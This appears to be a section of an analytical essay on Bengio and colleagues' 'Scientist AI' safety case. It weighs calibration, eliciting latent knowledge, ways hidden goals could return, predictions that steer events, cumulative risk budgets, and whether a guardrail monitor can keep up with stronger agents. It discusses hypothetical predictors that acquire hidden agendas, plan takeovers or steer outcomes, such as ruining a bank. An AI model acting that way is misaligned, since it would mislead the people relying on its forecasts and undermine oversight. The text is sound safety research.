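### Whether calibration does the work

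LawZero calls the rule against rewarding consequences "the heart of the safety case" in its announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The examples above support this. The bank forecaster is perfectly calibrated, yet training it on the results of its forecasts would teach it to ruin the bank. A program that answers 50% to every question is usually badly calibrated, but it is consequence-invariant and does not steer outcomes.

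Leaving out outcome-based reward is not enough either. Developers usually train a language model on text before any reinforcement learning. The model isn't rewarded for results at that stage, but it can still reproduce the goals of the people who wrote the text. Relabeling the data is meant to prevent this.

Calibration contributes to safety in two ways. The guardrail needs accurate harm estimates, and training toward the posterior gives the predictor a fixed target and penalizes departures from it. But adding good uncertainty estimates to an agent trained on outcomes would not protect against learned goals in the way Scientist AI is supposed to.

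### Eliciting latent knowledge

The predictor may not keep "X is true" separate from "people would say X". In Friedl and colleagues' weather example, "the sun shone" could come to mean "observers would report that the sun shone", and the predictor would still fit its data. In 2021, the Alignment Research Center set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a trained system to report what its internal representations indicate instead of what a person would say or accept.

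Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor uses the same words for a claim and for the fact it describes. One fact can help explain measurements, translations, contradictions and statements by many people. A substitute meaning would usually explain these less well and take longer to describe. The Explainer also has to state its reasons as sentences whose probabilities are consistent with each other, so people could look for hidden motives in those reasons.

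This reply is most convincing where measurements can expose false claims. If everyone shares a misconception and nobody has measured the relevant fact, only the prior separates the two meanings, as with real and recorded harm. Under the common prior that favors short theories, a meaning that takes 10 fewer bits to describe starts out 1,024 times as probable. Nobody knows which meaning has the shorter description for a statement such as "this action will harm people".

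Bengio and colleagues say their design does not fully solve the problem, because a network may contain information it cannot express in words. They argue that safety does not require a full solution, because a hidden goal would still have to produce coordinated errors about harm, which are unlikely according to the theorem if C and R are small. The safety case therefore depends even more on C and R, which nobody has measured.

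Researchers can already test some of this. They could ask a predictor both whether a claim is true and whether people would assert it, using well-known misconceptions with established answers. They could also check whether its answers stay the same when they paraphrase or translate the question.

### Ways for goals to return

Another objection is that accurate prediction may itself favor goal-directed systems. In the forum discussion *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one participant points out that developers fit predictors to past observations and do not instruct them to make their predictions come true. The counterargument is that the best-fitting model may be a consequentialist, a system that chooses actions for their results, because such systems are more general than collections of simple rules.

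The 2025 paper gives two reasons to doubt this. A theory of the world with a hidden agenda takes more bits to describe, so it has a lower prior probability. Planning a takeover would also use computing power that the network needs for accurate predictions. The first argument applies to the theories in the posterior, but the danger is in the network that approximates the posterior. No such prior governs that network's weights. The second argument does apply to the network, but predicting people who make plans already takes some ability to plan, so a goal might need little extra computing power.

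A user could also supply the goal by asking what an agent with a certain aim would do next, carrying out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that this would turn the system into an agent. They proposed using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous requests, and said laws and treaties would also be needed. The 2026 safety case does not cover agents built on the predictor.

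Business decisions could also reintroduce outcome-based reward. Suppose a company trains ten predictors, tries them on customers and keeps the one customers like best. The company has selected for consequences even though no training run rewarded them. The 2026 paper forbids choosing a saved version by its effects after deployment, so a company that followed this rule would have to give up a common way of improving a product.

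### Acting on the answers

A predictor without goals can still change the world, because people act on its answers. One remedy in the 2025 paper is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. In the bank example, this removes any advantage from starting a panic. But the answer may then be wrong once people read it, because it assumes that nobody was warned. If that assumption contradicts what the predictor has already learned, its probability is zero and the correct answer is undefined. Training could then produce any answer, including one that steers events. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a second copy of the predictor check whether releasing the answer would do harm.

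Small effects can also add up. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, just below the guardrail's threshold. If these effects add, 1,000 answers raise the log-odds by 10, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. The 2026 paper therefore has to assume that the whole deployment is safe enough even with the exact posterior. It suggests giving the system a total risk budget for all its answers, but leaves the details to later work.

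### Cost and timing

Bengio and colleagues want to train the long-term version from scratch, because a predictor built from an existing language model could inherit the habits they are trying to avoid. Developers would have to relabel an enormous amount of text, then train a network to approximate the posterior. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had so far used the proposed methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

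The 2026 paper argues that relabeling adds information without removing any, so the predictor could in principle recover everything an ordinary language model learns. It does not test whether current training methods can achieve this. Leading companies make their agents more capable through reinforcement learning on outcomes, which Scientist AI's developers rule out for the predictor. The developers expect the scaffold to provide planning and tool use instead, but they have not shown that it would match those companies' agents.

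Capability matters even if Scientist AI only monitors other systems. According to the 2025 paper, a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so a predictor that lags behind the leading agents could miss the dangers in their most sophisticated plans. The paper's short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing language model to explain and estimate risks. That could produce a useful monitor much sooner, but the 2026 safety case would not apply to it.
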